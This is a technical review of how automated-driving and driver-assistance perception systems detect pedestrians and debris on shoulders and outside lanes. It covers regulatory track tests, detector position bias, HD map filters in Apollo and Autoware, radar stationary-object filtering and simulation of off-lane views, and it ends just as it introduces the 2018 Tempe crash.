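Farm and construction vehicles work among people who look very different from city pedestrians. The OPEDD dataset, by Neigel and colleagues, contains 1,018 labelled images of 2,801 people in meadows, woods, farmland, paddocks and construction sites. Some are crouching, lying down or doing handstands, and many are partly hidden by plants or building materials.

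Mask R-CNN, a detector that outlines each person's pixels, had an AP of 0.39 after training on COCO, a general collection of everyday photographs. Further training on part of OPEDD raised its AP to 0.45, or from 0.68 to 0.80 under the looser 50% overlap requirement. This improvement from a small number of suitable images suggests that unfamiliar postures and surroundings had reduced the detector's accuracy.

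The study does not measure how much worse detectors perform outside the city, because it has no matching city test for the same detectors and COCO is not a driving dataset. A worker crouching in a field may be a fair stand-in for a motorist changing a wheel, but the background and the speed of the approaching vehicle are different.

An older tractor experiment shows how much such scores depend on the scoring rule. In *People in the weeds*, Tabor, Pezzementi and colleagues (2015) tested three image detectors on people among weeds and branches, often in postures other than standing. With a permissive overlap requirement, the three performed about equally well overall but failed in different ways. The choice of requirement strongly affected the scores because plants made it hard to place a box precisely. A detector might correctly detect a person in long grass beside a road and still lose points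 for drawing the box too small.

None of these experiments gives a miss rate for people on highway shoulders or in oncoming lanes, and neither TruckDrive nor the debris benchmarks split their results by these zones. The measured effects of distance, darkness and posture support only a guess about how well a system would detect a person on a shoulder at night.

### Where track tests place their targets

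Track tests use real vehicles instead of stored images and measure whether the whole car brakes in time. They cover driver assistance in cars that people buy, not the automated driving systems in robotaxis. Automatic emergency braking is now close to universal in the United States. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have met a pledge to fit it to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds.

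In May 2024, NHTSA issued FMVSS 127, a US performance standard for automatic emergency braking. That November, the Federal Register notice *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected an error in the test with a hidden pedestrian. Litigation and a regulatory freeze then left carmakers unsure when the rule would apply and in what form, according to Harris, Cheatum and Brown's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026).

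Most manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply. On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving the deadline to September 2031, in a notice announced as *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

The test layouts come from *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, as it stood in August 2026 in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. "Path" in this table means the line the centre of the car follows.

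| Test | Where the target starts | Where it would meet the car | Car speed, km/h | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult walks in from the right | 4 m right of the path | A quarter of the car's width in from its right side | 10–60 | Day |
| Adult walks in from the right | 4 m right of the path | Centre of the car | 10–60 | Day and dark |
| Adult runs in from the left | 6 m left of the path | Centre of the car | 10–60 | Day |
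| Child walks out from behind two parked cars | 4 m right of the path | Centre of the car | 10–50 | Day |
| Adult stands facing away | In front of the car | A quarter of the width in from the right | 10–55 | Day and dark |
| Adult walks ahead of the car | In front of the car | A quarter of the width in from the right | 10–65 | Day and dark |
| False braking: steel plate | Flat on the road, in the path | The car drives over it | 80 | Day |
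| False braking: two parked cars | About 2.25 m to each side of the path | Never | 80 | Day |

The mannequin ends up in front of the car in every test, but in four of them it starts outside a normal lane. A rough calculation shows that some of these four tests require the car to detect the mannequin while it is still outside the lane.

A car travelling at 60 km/h that brakes at 0.9 g must start braking at least 0.94 seconds before the impact would occur. If the car is in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane, the adult mannequin running from the left at 8 km/h crosses the lane line only 0.81 seconds before reaching the centre of the car. A car that ignored everyone outside its lane would therefore brake too late and hit the mannequin. If detection and the build-up of brake pressure take another 0.3 seconds, the system has to respond while the mannequin is still about a metre outside the lane.

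The adult mannequin that walks in from the right at 5 km/h, towards the centre of the car, crosses the lane line 1.3 seconds before the car would hit it. The same car could wait until the mannequin entered the lane and still stop.

The rule includes no test of whether a system detects a person who stays on the shoulder. It requires other vehicles and stationary objects to be at least 7.4 metres from the path on both sides, unless a test calls for them. In principle, a system could ignore every motionless person outside the lane and still pass all the tests.

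In the two false-braking tests, the car must not slow by an extra 0.25 g or more for a harmless object, either the steel plate it drives over or the parked cars it passes between. The parked cars leave about 1.35 metres on each side of a 1.8-metre-wide test car, so passing between them tests whether the system can tell a vehicle beside its path from one in it.

No equivalent test exists for bystanders, so a car that braked for everyone on the sidewalk would not fail. But the fault would quickly show up on public roads, and the car's designers would have good reason to make the system less responsive to people at the roadside. NHTSA is now asking for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected stops.

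Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, has moved away from testing on an empty track. Palao, Schram and colleagues explain in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that the 2026 tests are meant to reward systems that work under realistic variation, not just in ideal conditions. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) varies the speeds and starting positions in the basic scenarios and adds glare, obstructions and roadside infrastructure or clutter. In one variation, a pedestrian entering from the near side moves at 8 km/h.

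Clutter makes the test harder and more relevant to off-lane detection, because the system has to pick a person out from the objects around them. The programme's lane-departure tests also include oncoming and overtaking vehicles, so they cover traffic in places that a drifting car might enter. However, a car that recognises an oncoming van may still miss a person or a pallet in the same lane.

Euro NCAP also tests in the dark more often than FMVSS 127 does. MathWorks, whose software simulates the Euro NCAP scenarios, lists four groups of pedestrian tests run both by day and at night: adults crossing from the near side, adults crossing from the far side, adults walking along the road, and children coming out from behind an obstruction. FMVSS 127 tests the hidden child and the adult crossing from the left only in daylight.

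IIHS rates cars using mannequins that represent an adult crossing the road, a child stepping out from behind parked vehicles, and an adult near the edge of the lane with their back to traffic. The last mannequin is in the car's path, although it resembles a person at the roadside.

The same was true of the best-known roadside test, which the American Automobile Association (AAA) ran in 2019. AAA drove four car models at 20 mph towards two adult mannequins standing alongside the road with their backs to traffic, and the cars hit them in 80% of runs. A car travelling straight ahead can hit only what is in its path, so at least one mannequin must have stood partly in front of it. The result was poor for automatic braking in 2019, but it does not show that those cars detected people less well outside the lane.

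Newer cars have different sensors and software, so the 80% figure is now mainly of historical interest. But NHTSA reports that in preliminary tests, 2025 models still had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

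## How detectors come to depend on position, surroundings and viewpoint

A detector trained on street scenes learns what people look like, but it can also learn where they usually are. Training reinforces any pattern that reduces the loss, and location is a useful clue whenever the sensor data are ambiguous.

Bayes' rule shows how large the effect can be. The odds that a shape is a person equal the odds before looking at it, which depend on the place, multiplied by the strength of the sensor evidence. Suppose that a person is 200 times as likely as any other upright object to produce a certain blurred shape, and 5,000 times as likely to produce a certain clear one. The shares of people in this table are also invented:

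| Place | People among upright objects there | Probability of a person, blurred view | Probability of a person, clear view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidewalk | 1 in 50 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Shoulder | 1 in 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector reports the person on the sidewalk in both views, but the person on the shoulder only in the clear one. A neural network whose probabilities are accurate for ordinary traffic has to behave roughly as if it did this calculation, though it doesn't do so explicitly. This reduces errors overall, because most upright things on a shoulder are posts, but the detector misses the occasional stranded motorist, mainly at long range, in the dark or behind an obstruction, where the evidence is weak.

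A network can work out the location from the object's position in the image, from the scenery around it, or from a map.

### Position in the image

Convolutional networks, long the standard design for image detectors, apply the same small filters across the whole image, so a filter that responds to a head and shoulders should respond equally wherever they appear. At the border, however, part of the filter extends past the edge, where there are no values. Many networks fill this gap with zeros, which is called zero padding.

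The next table shows how three layers change a uniform strip of image. Each layer replaces every value with the sum of itself and its two neighbours, using zero for the missing neighbour at the edge.

| | At the edge | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| After layer 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| After layer 3 | 13 | 22 | 26 | 27 |

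By the third layer, the four positions hold four different numbers, even though the image was the same everywhere. Each additional layer carries the difference one step inward, and later filters can use it as a rough coordinate. If the network instead fills the gap with a copy of the edge value (mirror padding), every row stays uniform.

Islam, Jia and Bruce found a surprising amount of position information in common convolutional networks (*How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, 2020). In a follow-up, Islam, Kowal and colleagues traced this information to zero padding and found that networks without padding did not encode position (*Position, Padding and Predictions*, 2021). Position information improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others.

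Padding can also make a detector miss objects. *Mind the Pad* (2020) describes a traffic-light detector that failed to find lights in some parts of the image. With mirror padding, it detected lights there. Retraining with the new padding raised its AP from 0.80 to 0.83, and from 0.50 to 0.57 under a stricter overlap requirement. But changing the padding removes only one source of position information. Many newer detectors use transformers, which take the coordinates of each image patch as an input, so they can learn position without using the image border.

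The most thorough comparison of image zones comes from Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Zone Evaluation*. They divided each image into five nested zones, from an outer ring with 36% of the area to a central rectangle with 4%. They then calculated AP separately for the objects centred in each zone. These are some of their results on COCO, the collection of everyday photographs:

| Detector | AP, whole image | AP, outer ring | AP, centre |
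|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.401 | 0.298 | 0.457 |
| GFocal | 0.401 | 0.311 | 0.438 |
| Sparse R-CNN | 0.450 | 0.358 | 0.503 |
| YOLOv5-m | 0.452 | 0.360 | 0.467 |
| Deformable DETR | 0.461 | 0.363 | 0.512 |

All the detectors did worse in the outer ring, and the gap remained when the team compared only objects of similar size. Training had probably biased the networks toward detecting objects in the middle.

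To test this, the team cut 14,976 objects out of photographs, scaled them to one size and placed them in a three-by-three grid on a black background. Objects in the middle cell did not score best, and sometimes scored worst. But objects from the centre of their original photographs were easier to detect in every cell. The gap therefore came mostly from the objects' appearance, not their position. Photographers centre and focus on their subject, and the frame often cuts off objects at the edge, but the study did not isolate which differences mattered.

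None of the five datasets in the study shows driving, and nobody aims a car's camera at a subject. The edge of an image also corresponds poorly to the edge of a road. If a forward camera has a 90-degree field of view and a person stands 4 metres to the side of its axis, the person appears 5% of the way from the centre of the image to its edge at a distance of 80 metres, 40% at 10 metres and 80% at 5 metres. When a fast car must brake or swerve, the shoulder is still near the middle of the image, so weak detection at the image edge would matter more for a slow car with someone right beside it.

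Zheng and colleagues also showed that detection in each zone depends on how strongly the detector is trained there. When they reduced the number of training examples that counted near the border, the gap between the zones widened, and when they did the same in the centre, it reversed. An area without labels is an extreme case of this reduction. To even out the zones, they either made it easier for predictions near the border to count as correct examples during training or gave errors there more weight. They report that both changes eased the imbalance. Engineers could apply the same weights to shoulders and oncoming lanes instead of image borders, but the study did not test that.

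Another option is to vary where objects appear in training. A common method for lidar copies labelled objects, with their points, from one scene into another. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used a version that put each car at the same location in the new scene as in the old one, so the network saw more cars but none in new places. Teaching it about people on shoulders would require putting copies of people where the original data had few or none.

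### Surroundings

An early experiment, *What Makes a Place?* (Hawke, Bewley and Posner, 2017), deliberately used a detector's dependence on scenery. The researchers drove a 1-kilometre loop in Oxford twice. For each camera frame on one lap, they trained a small pedestrian detector on the background in neighbouring frames, then used it at the same spot on the other lap. With 10 to 100 neighbouring frames, these local detectors reached an average precision of 0.69, compared with 0.48 for a general detector of the same type.

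All these detectors started from the same general set of pedestrian pictures, so the improvement came from learning what was not a person on that particular stretch of street. A detector trained on the background of a whole lap scored only 0.31, because such a simple classifier could not separate people from such varied scenery. Modern networks can store far more, so the trade-off between covering more scenery and detecting people accurately is less severe. The experiment is mainly useful for showing that training on familiar scenery can raise a detector's pedestrian score without it learning more about pedestrians.

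Erasing objects from images shows how much a network relies on what is nearby. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) studied UperNet, a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to a category such as road or sidewalk. They erased one object at a time and had another network fill the hole with plausible background. Erasing a car noticeably changed how accurately UperNet labeled the road in 21% of images and the sidewalk in 22%, even though the road and sidewalk were still there. In one example, UperNet marked a sidewalk where there was none.

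The same weakness appeared in unedited photographs. The scores measure the overlap between the predicted area and the true one, from 0 to 1. The "erasure" columns show results for a network that had also trained on images with objects erased.

| Test images | Road, standard training | Road, with erasure | Sidewalk, standard training | Sidewalk, with erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 258 with cars | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
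| 149 without cars | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

Photographs without cars may differ in other ways, such as showing more country lanes, so the absence of cars may not explain the whole drop. The erasure experiment avoids this problem because it compares two versions of the same photograph.

Training on edited images reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. After this training, removing an object affected the network's recognition of the road in at most 9% of images and of the sidewalk in at most 14%. When the team chose the objects to erase at random, the network's average overlap across all categories fell from 0.377 to 0.320, because the editing network had to fill in large parts of the picture. The average rose to 0.385 when the team chose categories that the network already recognised easily and penalised it for still detecting the erased object.

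Confusing the road with the sidewalk is dangerous in itself for a swerving car, but the segmentation test did not measure whether the network missed people. The same study also tested a network that lists the objects in a photograph. In one picture of a small person flying a kite, the network scored "person" higher when the team erased the person than when they erased the kite. Across all 80 categories, it made this kind of error in 34% of cases. Training it to rank such pairs correctly reduced the figure to 25%.

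The kite example suggests that a network can detect a person partly by relying on the things that usually appear with people. A motorist lying beside a car at night has few of those things nearby. Shetty and colleagues also cite a 2018 experiment in which Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos pasted objects into scenes where they did not belong and found that detectors performed poorly on them.

A more direct test for driving would be to paste the same pedestrian into the lane, the sidewalk, the shoulder and the oncoming lane of one scene, at the same distance and equally visible. Any difference in detection would then come from the location and its surroundings. The test would also have to control for the pasting itself, since mismatched light or a sharp outline can make an inserted figure easier or harder to detect. No such study appears to have been published.

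### A map as an input

Engineers can give a detector a map so that it doesn't have to infer where the road is. *HDNET* (Yang, Liang and Urtasun, 2020) describes a lidar detector, first presented in 2018, that takes an HD map as part of its input. The detector arranges the lidar points on a grid seen from above, which extends 70 metres ahead of and behind the car and 40 metres to each side, and adds two kinds of map information.

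On a road that rises by one degree, the surface 70 metres ahead is 1.22 metres higher than a flat-road calculation would predict, enough for a detector to confuse a car's bonnet with its roof. HDNET therefore looks up the ground height at each point and subtracts it, so that every object's height is measured from the surface beneath it. It also adds a road mask, an extra layer of the grid with a 1 in each cell that belongs to the road and a 0 everywhere else.

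On a private dataset of more than a million frames, the same detector without a map had an AP of 0.818. Adding ground height raised the AP by 0.016, adding the road mask by 0.011, and adding both by 0.024. At 50 to 70 metres, adding both raised it by 0.055. The map helped most where the lidar returned the fewest points, as Bayes' rule would predict.

But a network that can always see the mask may learn that objects occur only where it contains a 1. If the map is then missing, the whole mask is 0, which looks like a world without roads. Yang and colleagues trained one network with the mask always present and another with the mask randomly blanked out, a technique called data dropout. This table gives the change in AP compared with a detector that never had a mask:

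| Share of test data with a map | Mask always present in training | Mask sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +0.008 | +0.008 |
| 50% | −0.064 | +0.003 |
| 0% | −0.116 | −0.002 |

Leaving the mask blank in some training frames removed almost all of the loss in detection performance when no map was available, and did not reduce performance when one was. This works because the network has to find objects in those frames from lidar alone, so it does not learn that a 0 in the mask means the cell must be empty.

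A stranded motorist presents a different problem, because the map is available and correct but marks the ground where the motorist is standing as 0. Dropout should help here too, but a network could learn to ignore the mask only when it is entirely blank and still rely on it when it shows the road. The published results don't separate objects on the mask from objects off it or give a separate score for pedestrians. Engineers could test this on existing data by comparing the miss rates on the two sides of the mask edge. They could also shift or erase parts of the mask in training, so that some labelled people appear on ground marked as 0.

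HDNET's mask covers roads because, according to the paper, "we mainly care about moving objects on the road". A mask with separate values for shoulders, sidewalks and medians would let a network associate some off-road places with people, but the network could also learn more precisely where people are rare.

*3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a survey, lists other ways to add a map, such as processing it in a separate network and merging the results. Another survey, *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022), describes a later design that improved the average scores of three lidar detectors, including PointPillars. A detector's average score can rise even if it gets worse in places where the map makes it less likely to predict objects. More recent work on map-like inputs includes *Scene Reconstruction as Mapping Priors for 3D Detection*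 (2026).

### What changes when the car brakes or swerves

Hard braking makes a car's nose dip, and a sharp turn makes the body lean. The cameras move with the body, so the street appears higher, lower or tilted in the image. Training data contain few such images because cars seldom brake or turn that hard.

A small tilt can cause a large error in estimated distance. Suppose a camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road and a person stands 50 metres ahead. The person's feet are 1.7 degrees below the horizontal. If braking tips the camera down by one degree and the software doesn't correct for it, the feet appear only 0.7 degrees below the horizontal, which corresponds to a distance of about 120 metres. Lidar avoids this error because it measures distance directly, but the same tilt shifts the apparent height of objects 70 metres away by 1.22 metres, as a one-degree slope does. Cars have motion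 sensors that can measure the tilt, so good software can correct for much of it.

A detector that has never trained on tilted views may do poorly on them even when it has the correct camera calibration. *BEVHeight++* (2023) describes a test in which researchers added random pitch and roll, mostly of less than two degrees, to camera images and updated the camera's recorded orientation to match. The score for detecting vehicles still fell from 50.73% to 16.35% for BEVFormer, a well-known camera-based detector.

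That is a severe drop for such small angles, but it is weak evidence of how well detectors work when a car brakes. The images probably came from fixed roadside cameras, which normally never tilt, whereas footage from a moving car regularly includes the tilt caused by bumps and gentle braking. The detector is also several years old, and it was tested on vehicles, not pedestrians.

Lidar networks can have a similar problem, depending on how they arrange the points. *DiSCO* (2020), a study of place recognition, explains that tilting the sensor moves an obstacle up or down in a panoramic lidar image, and that convolutional networks only partly tolerate such shifts. In a top-down grid, the obstacle stays in nearly the same cell and only its height changes.

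Swerving also turns the car relative to the road. If its heading changes by 10 degrees, the lane it is leaving runs diagonally across its grid, and the lane's centre 50 metres ahead is almost 9 metres off to one side. Cells straight in front of the car, which nearly always contained the lane in training, now contain the shoulder. A network that had learned to associate those cells with vehicles, and cells further out with people, would apply those associations to the wrong places. Random rotation in training should weaken this dependence on position. For its tests on KITTI, HDNET was trained on scans rotated by up to 5 degrees and shifted by up to 5 metres, but the paper doesn't measure the effect of these changes separately. They also move the people and the road together, so a person on the sidewalk stays there.

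The evidence for varying the camera angle is better. *Towards Domain Generalization for Multi-view 3D Object Detection in Bird-Eye-View* (2023) reports on detectors trained on nuScenes with artificial changes in pitch, roll and yaw (rotation to the left or right), then tested on data from other cars. Varying the yaw always helped on Waymo's data, where the cameras point in different directions from those in nuScenes. Varying the pitch helped greatly on Lyft's data, possibly because its cameras sit at a different height. The tests did not include the motion blur and rapid changes between frames that emergency manoeuvres also cause.

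### Simulating a drive outside the recorded lane

Collecting real data from swerves is dangerous, so companies and researchers rebuild recorded drives as virtual scenes and move a virtual car through them. One widely used method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents a street as many small, semi-transparent coloured blobs. Software adjusts the blobs' positions, shapes and colours until the rendered images match the recorded ones. The software models moving vehicles separately so that they can follow their own paths.

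The scene then looks right from the recorded route, but the cameras never recorded the far side of a parked van or the road surface from the next lane. *ViSE* (2025) explains that most methods work well for views between recorded positions but poorly for views outside them, where shapes distort and textures break down. Moving from the middle of a 3.6-metre lane to the middle of a 3-metre shoulder shifts the camera 3.3 metres sideways, well outside the recorded path.

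Recent systems repair the damaged views with a generative network. *ReconDreamer#* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has to train this network without real photographs from the shifted positions. It first renders the scene from the side and builds a second virtual scene from those flawed images. It then renders the second scene from the original route, where real photographs exist, and trains the network to turn the flawed images into the real ones. The network repairs the side views, which go back into the main scene. With each round, the flaws in the training examples become more like those the network will have to repair.

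They tested the result on Waymo recordings with the virtual camera 3 and 6 metres to the side. "Object match" measures, from 0 to 1, how well the objects a detector finds in the rendered image overlap the positions where labelled objects should appear. Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the general look of the rendered images with that of real ones, and lower is better.

| Method | Object match at 3 m | Object match at 6 m | FID at 3 m | FID at 6 m |
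|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street Gaussians | 0.498 | 0.374 | 131 | 213 |
| FreeVS | 0.505 | 0.465 | 104 | 121 |
| DriveDreamer4D | 0.457 | 0.159 | 113 | 262 |
| ReconDreamer | 0.539 | 0.467 | 94 | 149 |
| ReconDreamer++ | 0.572 | 0.489 | 72 | 112 |
| ReconDreamer# | 0.598 | 0.532 | 66 | 95 |

Every method got worse between 3 and 6 metres, but the newest lost only 11% of its object match, compared with 65% for DriveDreamer4D. On nuScenes, the newest method's match was lower, falling from 0.376 to 0.277. The comparison doesn't include an object match for the recorded route, so the loss over the first 3 metres can't be calculated.

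In *WildCity* (2026), the images from every method also got worse as the camera moved 1, 3 and 5 metres from its path. *PRG-Fusion* (2026) reports that some systems add structures that were not in the scene, while others blur lane markings or distort nearby vehicles, and that both faults are worse at 6 metres than at 3. The loss can be small with good methods. *RGE-GS* (2025) reports only a slight drop in image quality when the shift increased from one lane to two.

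Traffic signs are a useful check because they stand beside the road and their exact positions are on the map. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a test in which researchers moved the virtual front camera 1, 2 and 3 metres to each side and ran a sign detector on the images. In the original photographs, the detector found 5,734 of 8,046 large, fully visible signs, or 71%. In the rendered views, signs appeared farther from their true positions as the camera shift increased, and the detector missed some that were clearly visible in the photograph.

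These losses come from the simulator, and a real camera on the shoulder would take a clean picture, so a detector that fails in a simulated swerve might succeed in a real one. A detector could also succeed in the simulation and fail on the road, because a repair network could remove a half-visible person from the shoulder or turn an unclear shape into a convincing post. Liu and colleagues warn that their system may produce "a coherent but incorrect appearance" where the recording lacks detail.

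Realistic images can still have incorrect geometry. When the researchers added only the repeated training of the repair network to their previous system, the FID at 6 metres improved from 112 to 100, but lane markings matched their true positions slightly less well. They needed a better model of the road surface to improve both.

Most of these tests also move the camera sideways without tilting or turning it. *DriveRender* (2026) comes closer to a real manoeuvre by generating videos in which the car moves 1 or 3 metres to the side and then returns, but its scores measure how realistic the videos look, not whether a detector finds the people in them.

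Shifted views could be valuable as training data because they would show a detector what the shoulder looks like from a car driving on it. The ReconDreamer# results cover the quality of the images, not the performance of a detector trained on them. To show that such training works, researchers would have to train one detector with shifted views and one without, then compare them on real recordings from a car that had left its lane. They would also have to check that the simulator had kept every roadside pedestrian in place. If it erased a person but the label remained, the detector would learn to report people where none were visible.

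## Map filters and location rules between sensing and braking

Even when the sensors have measured an object clearly, a rule about its location can keep the car from reacting to it. Engineers add such rules mainly to prevent false alarms. Suppose a car passes 300 posts, bins, bushes and parked vehicles per mile, and its software misclassifies one in 100,000 of them as about to enter the lane. The car would brake unnecessarily about once every 333 miles, and each time the driver behind might run into it.

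Filters also save computing time, because many points in a lidar scan come from buildings, trees and other things that never move. A 2023 patent, *Static obstacle map based perception system*, describes software that finds fixed objects in advance from several recordings of the same place and leaves them out of the area it processes live. Unlike a plain map filter, the software can then add these objects back to the results, so the car still has guard rails on its list of objects.

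### Apollo's filter for lidar points

Apollo is driving software that the Chinese company Baidu publishes as open source, so outsiders can inspect its filter. Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception* describes a region of interest made up of the road surfaces and junctions in the HD map, which stores them as polygons. The software converts the polygons and the lidar points to the same coordinates, centred on the lidar. It then divides the ground within 70 metres of the car into a grid of 0.25-metre squares and marks each square as inside or outside the region. It keeps only the lidar points that are above squares marked as inside.

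The grid is 560 squares on each side. At one bit per square, it fits in about 39 kilobytes, so checking a point takes almost no time.

Developers can extend the region beyond the mapped boundary, but the default extension is 0 metres, which leaves no room for error. If the car's estimate of its heading is wrong by half a degree, the boundary shifts by 0.6 metres at 70 metres away, and a person just inside the edge of the road could fall outside the region. A person on the shoulder falls outside it even when the system works correctly, unless the mapmaker counted the shoulder as road surface.

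The effect on lidar detection is less clear. The documentation says the detector outputs obstacles inside the region, but by default the network's input features come from every point in the scan, including those outside it. The network may therefore respond to a person on the shoulder, and the code that processes its output determines whether that response becomes a detected object.

Apollo's rule for radar is simpler. It passes a radar object to sensor fusion, which merges the results from different sensors, only if the object is inside the region. Apollo relies on radar alone at long range, so if it discards the radar object for a car broken down on a shoulder outside the region, no other sensor makes up for the loss.

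Apollo has changed since Baidu wrote that description. According to the notes for Apollo's *Release 11.0* and earlier versions, CenterPoint, a newer lidar detector, became the default in release 9.0. But the map filter remains. An independent Chinese guide to Apollo's code, as it stood in April 2026, lists it as the second of seven steps in the lidar chain, before ground removal and detection. The guide also lists a filter after detection that works on the region's boundary.

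Newer versions do not necessarily discard points outside the region. *感知模块详述* ("The perception module in detail"), another Chinese guide, explains that each scan keeps all its points, along with separate lists of those inside the region and those above the ground. Developers can write their own filters or switch off the map input.

One optional component groups points that belong to no recognised object, but it uses only points inside the region. It could therefore report a fallen branch on the road, but not one on a shoulder outside the region.

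### Autoware's filter for objects

Autoware, another open-source driving system, filters objects after detecting them. Its *Perception component reference implementation design* describes the default setup for version 2.0.0, which runs two lidar methods side by side. CenterPoint detects known object types, such as cars and pedestrians. The other removes the ground and anything that matches a stored 3D map, then groups the remaining points into clusters. This second method can find solid objects that CenterPoint detects badly or has no category for.

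A lane filter then keeps the clusters that are on mapped lanes. According to Autoware's *detected_object_validation*, the filter's purpose is to "eliminate obvious false positives". By default, it removes objects of unknown type outside the mapped lanes, with no extra margin, and keeps vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians wherever they are.

Autoware's *Perception launch files* confirms that the lane filter is still the default in version 2.0.0. Developers can instead choose a position filter, whose default box reaches 100 metres ahead and 10 metres to each side, enough to include most shoulders. Choosing between these filters has no effect if they turn on an optional network that labels every lidar point. A separate Autoware page on the lane filter lists unknown objects as kept by default, so an assessor would have to check the settings on the actual car.

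A cluster that the filter removes can still affect the car, because Autoware sends the planning software all the lidar points that are not ground, including those from obstacles the car must avoid or stop for. These include the branch's points, but without a type, speed or predicted path. The planner also gets an occupancy grid, which gives the probability that each patch of ground holds an obstacle.

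How much this helps depends on the planner. Autoware uses a rule-based planner by default and offers a learned one as an option. The learned planner takes tracked objects as an input, but these exclude any cluster the lane filter has removed.

### People beyond the road edge

Autoware's *Run Out* describes a module dedicated to people who might enter the road. It looks for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists whose predicted path crosses the car's, and calculates when the person and the car will each be at the crossing point. If those periods overlap or come within half a second of each other, the module predicts a collision. The car slows once the module has predicted a collision continuously for 0.1 seconds, and plans a stop after 0.5 seconds.

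By default, the module ignores a predicted collision if the car would arrive first and could not stop in time by braking at 5 m/s². At 30 mph, stopping at that rate takes 18 metres. The module possibly does this because braking could leave the car in the person's way, but braking could also slow the car before an impact. Other parts of the software may still brake.

The map also affects these predictions. Mapmakers mark guard rails and fences, and by default Autoware cuts a person's predicted path where it meets one, according to *Others*, a page of its mapping rules. In the page's example, the predicted paths of children behind a playground fence could otherwise lead onto a nearby crosswalk.

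A guard rail on a highway is a weaker barrier. Stranded motorists may wait behind it for safety and later climb back over to reach their cars. The module predicts no movement past the rail while they are behind it, so it can predict that they will enter the road only after they have crossed, when they may be a step or two from traffic.

Crosswalks have the opposite effect. Autoware adds an attention area around each one, so the car also yields to people who cross nearby but outside the markings.

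### A pedestrian and a branch on the same shoulder

Suppose a pedestrian and a fallen branch are on a shoulder that the map does not mark as road or lane. The table shows how each system would treat them under its documented rules.

| Object on the shoulder | Apollo's documented filter | Autoware 2.0.0 with default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, recognised | Lidar points marked as outside; radar object withheld from fusion | Stays on the object list; run-out module checks for a path into the road |
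| Pedestrian, not recognised | Same | Cluster removed from the object list; points still reach the planner |
| Fallen branch | Same | Cluster removed from the object list; points still reach the planner |

Autoware's approach is better for pedestrians, but it protects only those the detector recognises. The network may fail to classify a motorist crouching beside a wheel as any known type. The clustering method can still add that motorist to the list of objects if they are in the lane, but if they are on the shoulder, the lane filter removes the cluster.

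This can produce a difference between lane and shoulder even if the detector works equally well in both. Suppose the detector fails to recognise 10% of crouching people everywhere, and clustering finds 90% of those. The object list then misses 1% of crouching people in the lane and 10% on the shoulder, where clustering results aren't used. Retraining the detector would narrow the gap. Changing one setting to use clustering results on the shoulder would also narrow it, but would cause more false alarms from bushes and signs.

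### Why radar systems ignore stationary objects

Many driver-assistance systems filter objects by movement instead of location. Radar measures how fast an object is approaching from the change in frequency of the reflected waves. If a car travelling at 30 metres per second is behind another doing 25, the gap closes at 5 metres per second. The car approaches everything fixed to the ground at about 30, so moving traffic is easy to separate from the scenery.

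A stopped car is much harder to separate from the stationary objects around it. At 100 metres, a stopped car straight ahead closes at 30.00 metres per second, and a road sign 4 metres to the side closes at 29.98. Older car radars also measured direction coarsely. A radar with a resolution of 3 degrees cannot separate objects less than about 5 metres apart at that distance, which is more than the width of a lane. Many older radars could not measure height, so a bridge or a metal plate in the road could look like a stopped vehicle.

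Designers often responded by making the software ignore radar objects that had never moved, unless a camera confirmed them. This rule applies everywhere, but it matters more on a shoulder, where almost everything is stationary, than in a lane of moving traffic. A motorist standing beside a broken-down car is hard for these radars to distinguish from the guard rail.

In August 2021, the US regulator NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after 11 crashes with stopped vehicles at scenes where emergency vehicles were present. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen its checks that drivers were paying attention. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked.

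NHTSA also began investigating Ford's BlueCruise in 2024, after two fatal night-time crashes into stationary vehicles on highways. In January 2025, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. The agency reported that, to limit false detections, Ford had designed the adaptive cruise control not to respond to stationary objects when the car is traveling at 62 mph or above.

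The Ford case shows that a designer may switch off a response on purpose. It does not show that detection is worse on shoulders, because the stopped vehicles in both fatal crashes were in travel lanes. Emergency vehicles often block a lane too. Radar filtering cannot explain every Tesla crash, since Tesla began leaving radar out of new cars in 2021.

An automated driving system with lidar needs such a rule less, because lidar measures the shape and position of a stopped car directly. Newer "4D" radars also measure height, which helps tell a bridge from a vehicle. Apollo has supported these radars since release 9.0.

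### The 2018 crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the software's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

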